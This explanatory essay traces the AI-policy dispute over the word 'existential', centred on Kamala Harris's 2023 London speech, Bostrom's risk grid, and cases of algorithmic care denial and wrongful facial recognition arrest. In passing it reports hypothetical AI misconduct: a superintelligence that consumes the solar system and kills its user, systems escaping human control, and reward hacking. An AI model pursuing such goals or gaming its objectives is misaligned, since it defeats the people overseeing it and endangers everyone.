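# Calling present AI harms "existential": Kamala Harris's 2023 London speech and the dispute over the word

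## What "existential" meant before November 2023

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, an "existential" risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of some loss from which humanity could never recover. On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States, asked in a London speech whether some of the harms AI already does to individuals were not also existential for them. By then researchers had used their technical definition for two decades, and two groups worried about AI had argued for years over which dangers deserved attention. But the researchers had borrowed the word, and most of Harris's listeners were probably more familiar with its other meanings.

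### The philosophical and ordinary senses

"Existential" was at first a scholarly word for anything to do with existence. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example dates from 1693, according to *An existential question* (2015), a history of the word on the language blog Grammarphobia. Thomas Barlow, later a bishop of Lincoln, had debated as an Oxford student whether it is better not to exist than to be miserable, and he wrote that annihilation deprives us of "that existential good". Barlow was referring to the existence of an individual person, not of a species.

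The philosophical sense comes from existentialism, a movement that began with Søren Kierkegaard in the 1840s and was developed in the twentieth century by Karl Jaspers and Jean-Paul Sartre. Existentialists focus on the individual, whom they see as free, responsible and formed by his own choices. The term "existential crisis" uses this sense to describe a person's doubt that life has a purpose, which can arise even when the person is physically safe.

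At least one philosopher, Nir Eisikovits of the University of Massachusetts Boston, had applied this sense to AI before Harris spoke. In a 2023 essay, reprinted in Scientific American as *AI Is an Existential Threat*, he argued that the danger was existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People who leave hiring, lending and viewing decisions to algorithms will get worse at judging for themselves, he wrote, and students who hand their essays to ChatGPT will lose an exercise that teaches them to think. In his view, the species would survive, but its way of existing would become poorer. He thought that talk of cataclysm hid these subtler harms.

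In politics and journalism, the usual phrase is "existential threat", meaning a threat to the continued existence of some named thing. Merriam-Webster's *Trending* (2020) dates the phrase to the 1960s, though its example is closer to Sartre than to politics. In 1967 a Florida newspaper reported a clergyman's view that existence and its meaning were the great threat to women entering their thirties. By January 2015 the thing threatened could be a nation or a religion. The Spectator's *Existential threat* (2015), a language column, cites a journalist's remark that Islamic fanatics did not pose the kind of existential threat that Hitler's Germany had, and a letter to the *Times* calling the ideology of the *Charlie Hebdo* attackers an existential threat to Islam itself.

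Dictionary.com made "existential" its word of the year for 2019. The site's *From existential threats to existential choices* (2019) reports that searches for the word rose 179 percent after Senator Bernie Sanders called climate change an existential crisis, and more than 1,000 percent after Joe Biden called President Trump "literally an existential threat to America". Mark Zuckerberg used the word about a proposal to break up companies like Facebook. Harris called climate change an existential threat in the vice-presidential debate of October 2020, and Merriam-Webster recorded an 8,000 percent jump in lookups that day.

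Not all of these speakers meant that something would literally cease to exist. Dictionary.com took Biden to be saying that Trump was undermining the values that make the country what it is. A linguist makes a similar observation about newspaper headlines in Oxford University Press's *Can a word have an existential crisis?* (2024). When the *New York Times* reported that Iowa faced an existential crisis, the headline meant an identity crisis, not that the state might disappear. The linguist regards such drift as natural and isn't worried by it. Grammarphobia was more critical in 2015. It found "existential struggle" in reports on jazz, shipping and parenting, and concluded that many people now used the word simply to sound urgent. The ordinary sense was therefore already loose well before anyone in AI policy argued about it, and it had never set a minimum size for the thing under threat.

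### The technical sense

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the term its technical meaning. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted risks by how many people they reach and how badly they affect each one, and reserved "existential" for the worst combination. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

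The word "permanently" in Bostrom's definition excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, or even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. The definition does include futures in which humanity survives but its development is blocked for good. Bostrom called some of the excluded disasters extremely horrible, but he also wrote that the worst catastrophes on record, including the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. Readers concerned mainly with the people who suffered in those catastrophes may well find that hard to accept.

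Bostrom's list of ways the world could end included AI from the beginning. One entry is a "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine far cleverer than people that has the wrong goal. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later shortened the definition. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is anything that threatens such a catastrophe. Insiders often shorten "existential risk" to "x-risk". The catastrophe can take three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers a simpler definition, that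 an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds at least two problems with it.

### The safety camp and the ethics camp

The group loosely called the safety camp is mainly concerned with extinction or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built by current methods would escape control and kill everyone. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this concern into a technical program. Its problems include reward hacking, where a system earns its score without doing what its designers intended, and scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise a machine whose work they cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk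 as a long-term moral priority, has strongly influenced the field.

The ethics camp consists of researchers and civil rights, labor and consumer groups whose main concern is present harms: discrimination, wrongful arrest, deepfake abuse, disinformation and job loss. Its researchers work on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see a social system passing on old inequities and ask whose values the objective represents. The ethics camp therefore favors regulation and giving affected people a say in design, as well as better code. Many in this camp also make the distraction claim, that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now.

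The quarrel predates ChatGPT. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper from January 2020, discusses an earlier writer's division of the field into "presentists" and "futurists" and reports hostility between them. Presentists called long-term concerns overblown and a distraction, while some futurists held that long-term problems dwarfed any near-term ones. The paper presents this hostility as the reason people kept proposing to reconcile the two.

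Both labels are rough, and many people belong under both. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 percent of co-author links joined people in the same camp. But 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. This test is generous, since a single keyword is enough, but the result still makes it hard to picture two entirely separate groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,536 papers for how far each engages with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as "disengagement". Any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score, so the figure must include much ordinary specialization as well as real avoidance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against caricaturing safety researchers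 as all committed to strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most, and ethics researchers as denying what AI can do.

### How extinction entered AI policy in 2023

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), used the technical vocabulary, listing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

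Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same three chief executives signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already feel from AI also need addressing, but the signed statement did not mention them.

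The sentence uses the word "extinction" rather than "existential". "Extinction" is narrower, since it leaves out Ord's collapse and dystopia, but it needs no definition. The organizers explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the safety camp holds its discussions, they used the camp's own shorthand. They hoped to move "AI x-risk further into the overton window", meaning the range of ideas that the public takes seriously. Some of the press went back to the older word. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent told readers of Australia's ABC that the signatories thought AI was a potential existential threat to humanity.

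Sunak quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center. He warned of AI-assisted weapons, fraud and child abuse, and of the "most unlikely but extreme" case in which humanity loses control of AI completely. He said that people need not lose sleep over that case and that some experts thought it would never happen. He too avoided the word "existential". He also announced an AI Safety Institute that would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Experts in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected that speculative catastrophe was still getting more attention than harms already under way.

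The summit had a narrower remit than the institute. It was to cover two kinds of risk from "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. The organizers wanted governments to reach a shared understanding of these risks and agree on how to work on them together. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined AI safety broadly enough to include harm to individuals and groups. But it left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's domestic policy.

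That division of labor is defensible, since those forums existed and a two-day meeting of about 100 people cannot cover everything. The ethics camp disagreed with it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already complained in July that the term "frontier model" "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that most of the civil society groups that came for the summit met at the British Library because they were not invited to the summit itself.

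Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Its strongest phrase, "serious, even catastrophic, harm", is about the most capable models. It also mentions fairness, bias and privacy and calls such issues "critically important", but the future cooperation it sets out is mainly about frontier risks.

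The word "existential" appears in the notes of the summit's first day of discussions, which the British government published on 1 November. In the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, participants concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", but that the evidence could not rule one out for future systems. In the session on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, the first conclusion was that the frontier AI already known poses "an existential threat to democracy", and to human and civil rights, fairness and equality. Both conclusions appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a few lines apart. They are compatible only if the first session used the word in Bostrom's sense and the second used it in the sense familiar from politics.

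## What Harris said in London

Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, during the summit's first day of talks at Bletchley Park. About 250 people from companies, universities, civil society and partner countries attended. The speech lasted a quarter of an hour and was mostly about American AI policy. She discussed the word "existential" in only a few paragraphs near the beginning.

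### The passage

In the official transcript, Harris (2023) starts with the good that AI might do, such as new medicines, better harvests and help with climate change. She then warns of cyberattacks on a scale nobody has yet seen and AI-designed biological weapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". She says people often call these the existential threats of AI "because, of course, they could endanger the very existence ...". She calls them profound and says they demand global action.

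She goes on to say that other threats also demand action, namely those that are already doing harm and "which, to many people, also feel existential". She gives four examples. When a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his healthcare plan, she asks, "is that not existential for him?" She asks the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned for something he did not do because of biased facial recognition. Finally, she asks whether it is not existential for democracy when people around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-enabled disinformation.

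Harris concludes that a definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", by which she means threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and "our most vulnerable populations". She says we must manage all of them if AI is to be truly safe.

Harris called the present harms "additional" and said they "also" demand action. She did not say that extinction was unlikely or that talking about it distracts from present harms. She also did not say which threats a government should deal with first if it cannot deal with them all at once.

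White House staff gave reporters excerpts of the speech in advance, and Bilbassy-Charters (2023) passed them on to the rest of the press in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. In the excerpts, the sentence about defining AI safety has an unqualified "we must". Harris added "I offer" when she delivered it, which makes it sound more like a proposal. The excerpts also leave out all four questions and go straight from "feel existential" to "Accordingly".

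### Feeling existential, being existential and belonging to AI safety

The *New York Times* headline was "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". White House staff seem to have been content with it, since their *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future* listed it among the day's coverage. Other reporters led with something else. Stickings (2023), *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, began with her remark that AI could bring both "profound good" and "profound harm". The *Times* headline is a reasonable guess at what Harris meant, but it is stronger than anything she said. Her passage contains three separate claims, and she committed to some more firmly than others.

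One claim, which Harris stated outright, is that some present harms feel existential to many people. This is hard to dispute, but not much follows from it. People can feel that their lives are over and later recover, and the safety camp can accept that they feel that way.

A stronger claim is that these harms really are existential for somebody. Harris never quite asserted this in the speech, but she asked about it four times, in a form that expects the answer yes. Her audience had to supply the answer and decide what "existential" meant, so listeners with different definitions could each think they had understood her. A listener who had Bostrom's definition in mind would answer no about the man, the woman and the family, and probably about democracy too, since a democracy can fall and later return. A listener used to the political phrase "existential threat" would probably say yes about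 democracy and might hesitate over the others.

The remaining claim is that AI safety should cover these harms. It is the only claim Harris presented as a definition, and the term she defined was "AI safety". She did not define "existential" beyond explaining why people use it for the largest threats. The White House summary presents the definition as the day's main news, stating that the vice president "defined AI safety". The word "existential" appears in the summary only in the *Times* headline.

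Listeners could accept Harris's definition without accepting the point of her four questions, or the reverse, although her "Accordingly" suggests that the definition follows from them. Someone could put wrongful imprisonment under AI safety because a faulty AI system caused it, without calling it existential. The British government's own broad definition of AI safety had done much the same. Someone could also agree that an algorithm had ruined a man's life by cancelling his healthcare plan, but think that insurance regulators should deal with it rather than people who work on AI safety. Harris uses the questions to persuade listeners to treat the man's loss of his healthcare plan with some of the urgency they already give to biological weapons.

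The wider definition was also useful to the administration. Harris reminded her audience that she and President Biden had been working on deepfakes, privacy violations and algorithmic discrimination since before generative AI became famous. That work produced the AI Bill of Rights, a White House blueprint for protecting people's rights when companies and agencies use AI. All of this counts as AI safety under her definition, but little of it would under one limited to the most capable models. Her definition also covers most of the measures she described next, which included a national program for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, tools to help consumers recognize AI-generated pictures and sound, and a rule requiring developers to send the government their safety test results. She added that existing laws on privacy and consumer protection already apply to AI companies.

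### A man, a woman, a family and a democracy

Harris's four questions are similar, but the thing under threat changes. She asks about the older man and the woman as individuals. In the young father's case, she asks about his family, even though he is the one in prison. Her last question is about a threat to a system of government.

A democracy, a person and a family can stop existing in different ways. Harris had just explained that the largest threats are called existential because they endanger humanity's existence. That explanation applies easily to democracy, which can come to an end, and the summit's session on AI in society used the word in the same way that day. It also applies to the older man if he needs treatment to stay alive, though Harris does not say that he is ill. It is harder to apply to the woman and the family. The woman's partner may well be a danger to her life, but Harris's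 question is about the photographs, which threaten her reputation, her safety and perhaps her sense of who she is. The father's family may lose his income and years of his company without ceasing to be a family. For these two, "existential" seems to mean something closer to "devastating".

The four cases also differ in whether the AI fails. The healthcare plan and the police rely on systems that make mistakes, while the abusive partner and the people spreading disinformation use tools that work as they want. Better testing might have helped the older man and the young father, but it would do little for the woman because the tool used against her did not malfunction.

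Harris's "full spectrum" was closer to a list of who might get hurt than to the scale from small harms to large ones that the phrase suggests. The entries overlap, since vulnerable people are also individuals and live in communities. Communities are on the list but have no example of their own among the four questions. She gave no way to compare the harms, either by how many people they reach or by how badly they affect each person.

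Losing a job is not one of the four examples, and Harris did not call unemployment existential elsewhere in the speech. She came closest when she said that AI made in one country can affect "the lives and livelihoods of billions of people" elsewhere, and when she announced that ten foundations would help to protect workers' rights, among other aims.

### The largest threats in the speech

Harris's account of the largest threats is loose as well. In a single sentence, she described her examples as endangering both "the lives of millions" and the existence of humanity, which numbers about eight billion people. The Second World War killed tens of millions, and Bostrom did not count it as existential. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would have to be far worse to meet his definition. Some researchers worry about diseases of that kind, but Harris did not argue that AI could lead to one.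 She only reported that people "often" call threats like these existential.

Both of her examples are also cases of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to harm others. She did not mention the possibility of humans losing control of an advanced system, although it was on the summit's agenda and is one of the safety camp's main concerns. Sunak had raised it in his speech the week before.

White House staff also used the word loosely. In background material for reporters that day, they described cyberattacks and bioweapons as "catastrophic threats" that people often call existential, as if the two words meant the same. People in the safety camp usually distinguish them. Harris departed from the technical sense of "existential" at both ends of her spectrum, so anyone in that camp who objected to her using it for a cancelled healthcare plan could also have objected to her using it for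 cyberattacks.

### "Existential to whom?"

The background material went out at 13:16 London time, about half an hour before Harris began. Reporters could attribute it to a White House official but not name the person. Bilbassy-Charters reproduces the material, which explains the purpose of the passage more directly than Harris did.

The official wrote that many people in the debate wanted governments and companies to have "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. Harris agreed that these risks were profound, but she used her time in Britain to argue that the world must also deal with harms affecting people every day, such as bias, discrimination and disinformation. The official wrote that Harris believed "we can and must address both categories of harm". This reads like a reply to the summit's agenda, although the official does not criticize the British hosts.

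The official also reported that Harris had often asked "existential to whom?" when she talked about AI, though the question is not in the speech. The official explained that the catastrophic risks in the headlines are existential to humanity, while "the harms being felt right now can feel existential to individuals". So even the White House official described the present harms only as feeling existential. This is the most modest of Harris's claims, and people can accept it without changing the technical definition.

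"Existential to whom?" was one of several questions about "who" that Harris thought AI policymakers should keep asking, the official wrote. The others were whose biases go into the code, whose interests it serves, who gains when companies adopt AI quickly, who suffers most when something goes wrong, and who has taken part in the decisions. The official added that past periods of technological change had often left behind workers, women, communities of color and people outside the richest countries. Seen this way, "existential to whom?" is more about whose losses policymakers consider than about what the word means.

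The claim that Harris "often" asked the question is hard to confirm, because the official gives no date or occasion and Harris does not seem to have used the phrase on the record before London. She may well have used it in private meetings.

Harris had already raised most of the full spectrum of risks before the London speech, though not under that name. After meeting the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, Harris (2023) warned in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* that AI could make people less safe, violate their privacy and civil rights, and weaken their "faith in democracy".

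On 12 July she invited ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights groups to her ceremonial office, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Mary Anne Franks of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative. According to the official readout, White House (2023), they told her about scammers who use AI to target older people, a biased algorithm that kept women from getting job interviews, and automated trackers that push warehouse workers to skip breaks and move too fast. CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* reports that they also discussed deepfakes. The London speech also mentions an older person and a woman, though AI harms them in different ways, and it does not mention warehouse workers.

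One of the guests, Alexandra Reeve Givens, made a version of the distraction claim to Harris directly. Givens runs the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. In remarks that CDT (2023) published, she warned that the recent focus on generative AI, or on the long-term risks of highly capable models, could distract from the harm AI was already doing to Americans. She asked the administration to keep working on these harms "even as you address other AI issues too". In London, Harris also asked for attention to present harms in addition to the attention the largest risks were getting, but she did not include the warning about distraction.

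Harris probably did not get the whole idea from this meeting, though. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023) includes a White House briefing, written before the guests had spoken, that already contains the scams, the hiring algorithm and the warehouse trackers. The briefing also contains a line Harris used both that day and in London, that choosing between innovation and protecting the public is a "false choice". Givens used the same phrase. Harris told the group that innovation must not mean "trampling on people's rights", according to TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023). Neither the readout nor Gaynor's notes contains the word "existential", but Gaynor recorded only a few highlights of Harris's eight-minute opening remarks, so Harris could have used it there.

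Her earlier career may also explain why the woman, the older man and the worry about democracy were among her London examples. According to the same briefing, she led prosecutions over the online harassment of women and girls as attorney general of California. Her office also credited her with a long record of protecting older people from online scammers, and as a senator she took part in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

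### What Harris said afterwards

The next day at Bletchley Park, Harris went further than she had in the speech, where she had offered a definition of AI safety and asked questions about the word "existential". Talking to reporters after the summit sessions, Harris (2023) said that we should define existential threats "not only by what they may be but who they may harm", and that "the definition of an existential threat may differ depending on who is involved" as a result. Making the definition depend on the victim directly challenges the technical sense, in which the victim is always humanity. However, she was speaking without a text and presented the remark as a summary of what people had heard the day before, so she may not have meant to add anything.

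A reporter then said that she had called AI-generated disinformation an existential threat to democracy. Harris did not correct this, but she did not repeat the word "existential". She called disinformation "one of the greatest threats to democracy" and talked about 2016. She also said that civil society should have a voice in "defining safety, defining risk, and defining who is vulnerable".

Two years later she wrote *107 Days*, which is mainly about her 2024 presidential campaign. She lost that election to Donald Trump, and Fortune (2025) describes passages in the book about her shock and grief at the result.

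Harris made her clearest recent statement on AI risk in Seoul on 14 October 2026. Speaking at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, she told governments and companies to act immediately against three existential dangers: cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control. "My concern is that the window is shutting," she said of the chance to put safeguards in place, according to The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026). She also wanted the United States to work with China on international rules, despite their rivalry. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026), an AI-assisted summary that draws on a Forbes report, adds that she compared the task with past efforts to regulate nuclear technology. She denied that the country must choose between winning the AI race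 and keeping AI safe, much as she had rejected the "false choice" of 2023.

Two of the three dangers also appeared in her London speech, although "AI-enabled weapons" covers more than biological ones. Loss of control is new, and it brings her list much closer to the safety camp's. Neither report of the Seoul event mentions any of her four examples from 2023. She may now reserve "existential" for dangers to very large numbers of people. The occasion may also explain their absence, since she was at a foreign policy institute talking about risks that China and the United States share, and harms like a cancelled healthcare plan are less obviously a matter for international agreement. Both reports are short, and neither suggests that she has taken back what she said in London.

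## Threats to a person, to an institution and to humanity

At Bletchley Park, Harris said that the definition of an existential threat may depend on who is involved. She did not supply such a definition, but one could say that a threat is existential for S if it could end S, or permanently destroy what S needs in order to go on. S can be a patient, a family, a newspaper, a state or the human species. "Existential" is then a relative term, like "poisonous". Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but harmless to most people, so anyone who uses either word has to be ready to say for whom.

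In the technical sense, S is humanity. Extinction would end humanity, and Bostrom's other possibility, a permanent and drastic loss of potential, corresponds to the second half of the definition only if "go on" means more than staying alive. Under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, people would still eat, work and have children, yet Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom allowed for this in 2002 by calling a risk "terminal" if it would either annihilate its targets or cripple them irreversibly, leaving them far less able to live "the sort of life they aspire to".

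*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, objects that people could then live through a "terminal" event, and adds that most writers seem to use "existential risk" only for the death of our species. The objection to the word "terminal" is fair, but anyone who accepts that a permanently ruined existence counts for humanity will find it hard to explain why it shouldn't count for a person.

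A threat can meet the definition even if nobody feels threatened. A patient, for example, may face a deadly interruption of treatment without knowing it. Nor does it matter whether S deserves to continue, so a lasting peace could be existential for an arms manufacturer. Bostrom later made a similar point about humanity, that an existential catastrophe need not, by definition, be bad all things considered, though he expects that it usually would be.

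The weakest part of the definition is the word "could". Driving to work could kill the driver, so under this definition it is an existential threat to him, though people don't call it that because the chance is small. Calling a threat existential for someone therefore doesn't establish how likely the harm is or how many others face it.

### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the number of people at risk, and intensity, which he later renamed severity, is how badly each of them would be harmed. He left probability aside and arranged the other two in a grid, with an example in each cell.

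| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom distinguishes endurable harms, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, from terminal ones. For a single person, his examples of terminal outcomes are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. For a group, they are genocide and permanent enslavement. One person's death and the end of humanity are both terminal but differ in scale. In its technical sense, "existential" refers only to terminal harms to humanity as a whole, while the extended sense covers terminal harms at any scale.

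One event can belong in several cells, depending on whose fate is considered. The ten-year Reich that Bostrom excluded from the existential risks is global and endurable, but he adds in parentheses that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. Similarly, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities most likely to be hit. The 2002 paper therefore already contained the idea that a harm can be terminal for somebody, although Bostrom did not use the word "existential" for it.

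Bostrom (2013) expanded the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He renamed the terminal column "crushing", which he defined as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and added a column for imperceptible harms such as the loss of one hair. He also added two rows above the global row, one for harms that affect many generations and, at the top, one for harms that affect all or almost all future generations. An existential risk now had to be crushing and belong in the top row.

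IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* suggests that Bostrom may have added generations to his scale because of aging. Aging kills nearly everyone who lives long enough, so it looks both global and terminal on the 2002 grid, but it does not end humanity, because people have children first. The essay also calls the new scale incoherent and proposes measuring separately how widely a harm spreads and how long it lasts.

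The revision also reclassified at least one kind of disaster. In 2002 Bostrom classed a ten-year Reich as endurable because he was asking whether humanity would recover. By 2013 he was asking what a disaster would do to the people living through it, so he classed "ephemeral global tyranny" as crushing. It still does not count as existential, since later generations would escape it. The newer grid keeps the technical definition of "existential" but shows how bad such a period would be for its victims, which the older one did not.

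### Denied care

Harris asked about an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. The closest well-documented case began two weeks after her speech, when patients' families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to government health insurance for older people. Unlike the man in Harris's example, they kept their plans but lost payment for particular care, usually a stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital.

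According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients to predict how long the patient should need care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, whatever the patient's doctors advised, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the prediction.

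The harms they describe vary widely. Glennette Kell's doctor had sent her to a nursing facility for about three months while pins held her leg in place. After two weeks, UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. She won an appeal, but a second denial had arrived the day before the decision, and she ended up paying about $10,000 herself. After her next operation she went home without care because she expected another refusal. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth covered his care for less than three weeks in July 2022, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Jackie Martin went home after a denial and died three days later.

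Kell's case is severe but largely reversible. A court could make the insurer repay her, but it could not restore the weeks of care she went without. Lokken received the care, so the clearest loss was his family's money. Martin's case is terminal if the denial caused his death. The plaintiffs imply that it did, but no court has ruled on this.

Patients normally have to finish a four-stage appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from this rule, partly because they had shown irreparable harm, meaning an injury that paying the benefits later cannot remedy. He cited their allegations of worsening injuries and deaths. A judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so his ruling does not establish that an algorithm killed anyone.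 He let two contract claims go forward and dismissed the other five because federal Medicare law overrides them.

Tunheim's standard for irreparable harm is lower than Bostrom's "terminal". A patient who misses a month of therapy may walk badly for the rest of his life, which no payment can fix, and still have a life he values. But the legal test is useful because it separates the decision from the harm. An insurer can reverse a denial at any time, but the patient may have died by then. The plaintiffs quote a hospital executive who said the full appeals process can take up to two and a half years, and they say that Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, died while their appeals were pending.

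UnitedHealth disputes the central allegation. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said the tool helps inform families and caregivers about what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In the same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how it developed and used nH Predict, but left open whether the tool decides coverage. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the program in 2019. The timing suggests the program may have contributed to the increase, though other changes in the company's practices could have too. The two sides were still arguing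 about damages in August 2026, including whether customers could recover part of their premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

The best-known number in the case is a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that this is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong is likely lower. The plaintiffs' other striking figure, that only 0.2 percent of patients appeal, comes from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

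Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 its insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12 percent of these denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. Over 300,000 denials were therefore reversed, and about 2.8 million were never challenged. Some of the unchallenged denials must have been wrong too. These totals cover every kind of denial, with or without an algorithm. They show how many people a bad system could reach, but they can't be used to count the people it has ruined.

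### Wrongful arrest

In June 2021, security staff at a military base in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother who lived nearby and had never been to Maryland, on Maryland arrest warrants. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union, traces the mistake to a security camera picture of someone committing bank fraud, which a bank investigator sent to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software, which returned Williams's name. Detectives compared the two faces by eye, thought they looked similar and did not check whether she could have been in Maryland.

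Williams spent six months in jail and lost her job. In December, when no charges remained, the jail released her halfway across the country from her home, with no phone or money. Yu and Wessler write that five years after the arrest she is still trying to recover and worries that it could happen again.

Yu and Wessler name fourteen people whom American police have wrongly arrested after a false match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports another case that has since come to light. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to continue, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion.

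That makes at least fifteen known cases since 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives "at least nine" as of March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth, but Yu and Wessler include him in their fourteen. The true number is probably higher than any of these, because police do not always disclose how they found a suspect. In Williams's case, they kept the facial recognition search from the court that issued the warrant.

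Bostrom's example of a terminal prison sentence is one that lasts for life. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he did not commit. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Jailing an innocent man for that long is terrible, but it is far from a life sentence. On the evidence so far, wrongful arrest after a false match is a severe but reversible harm.

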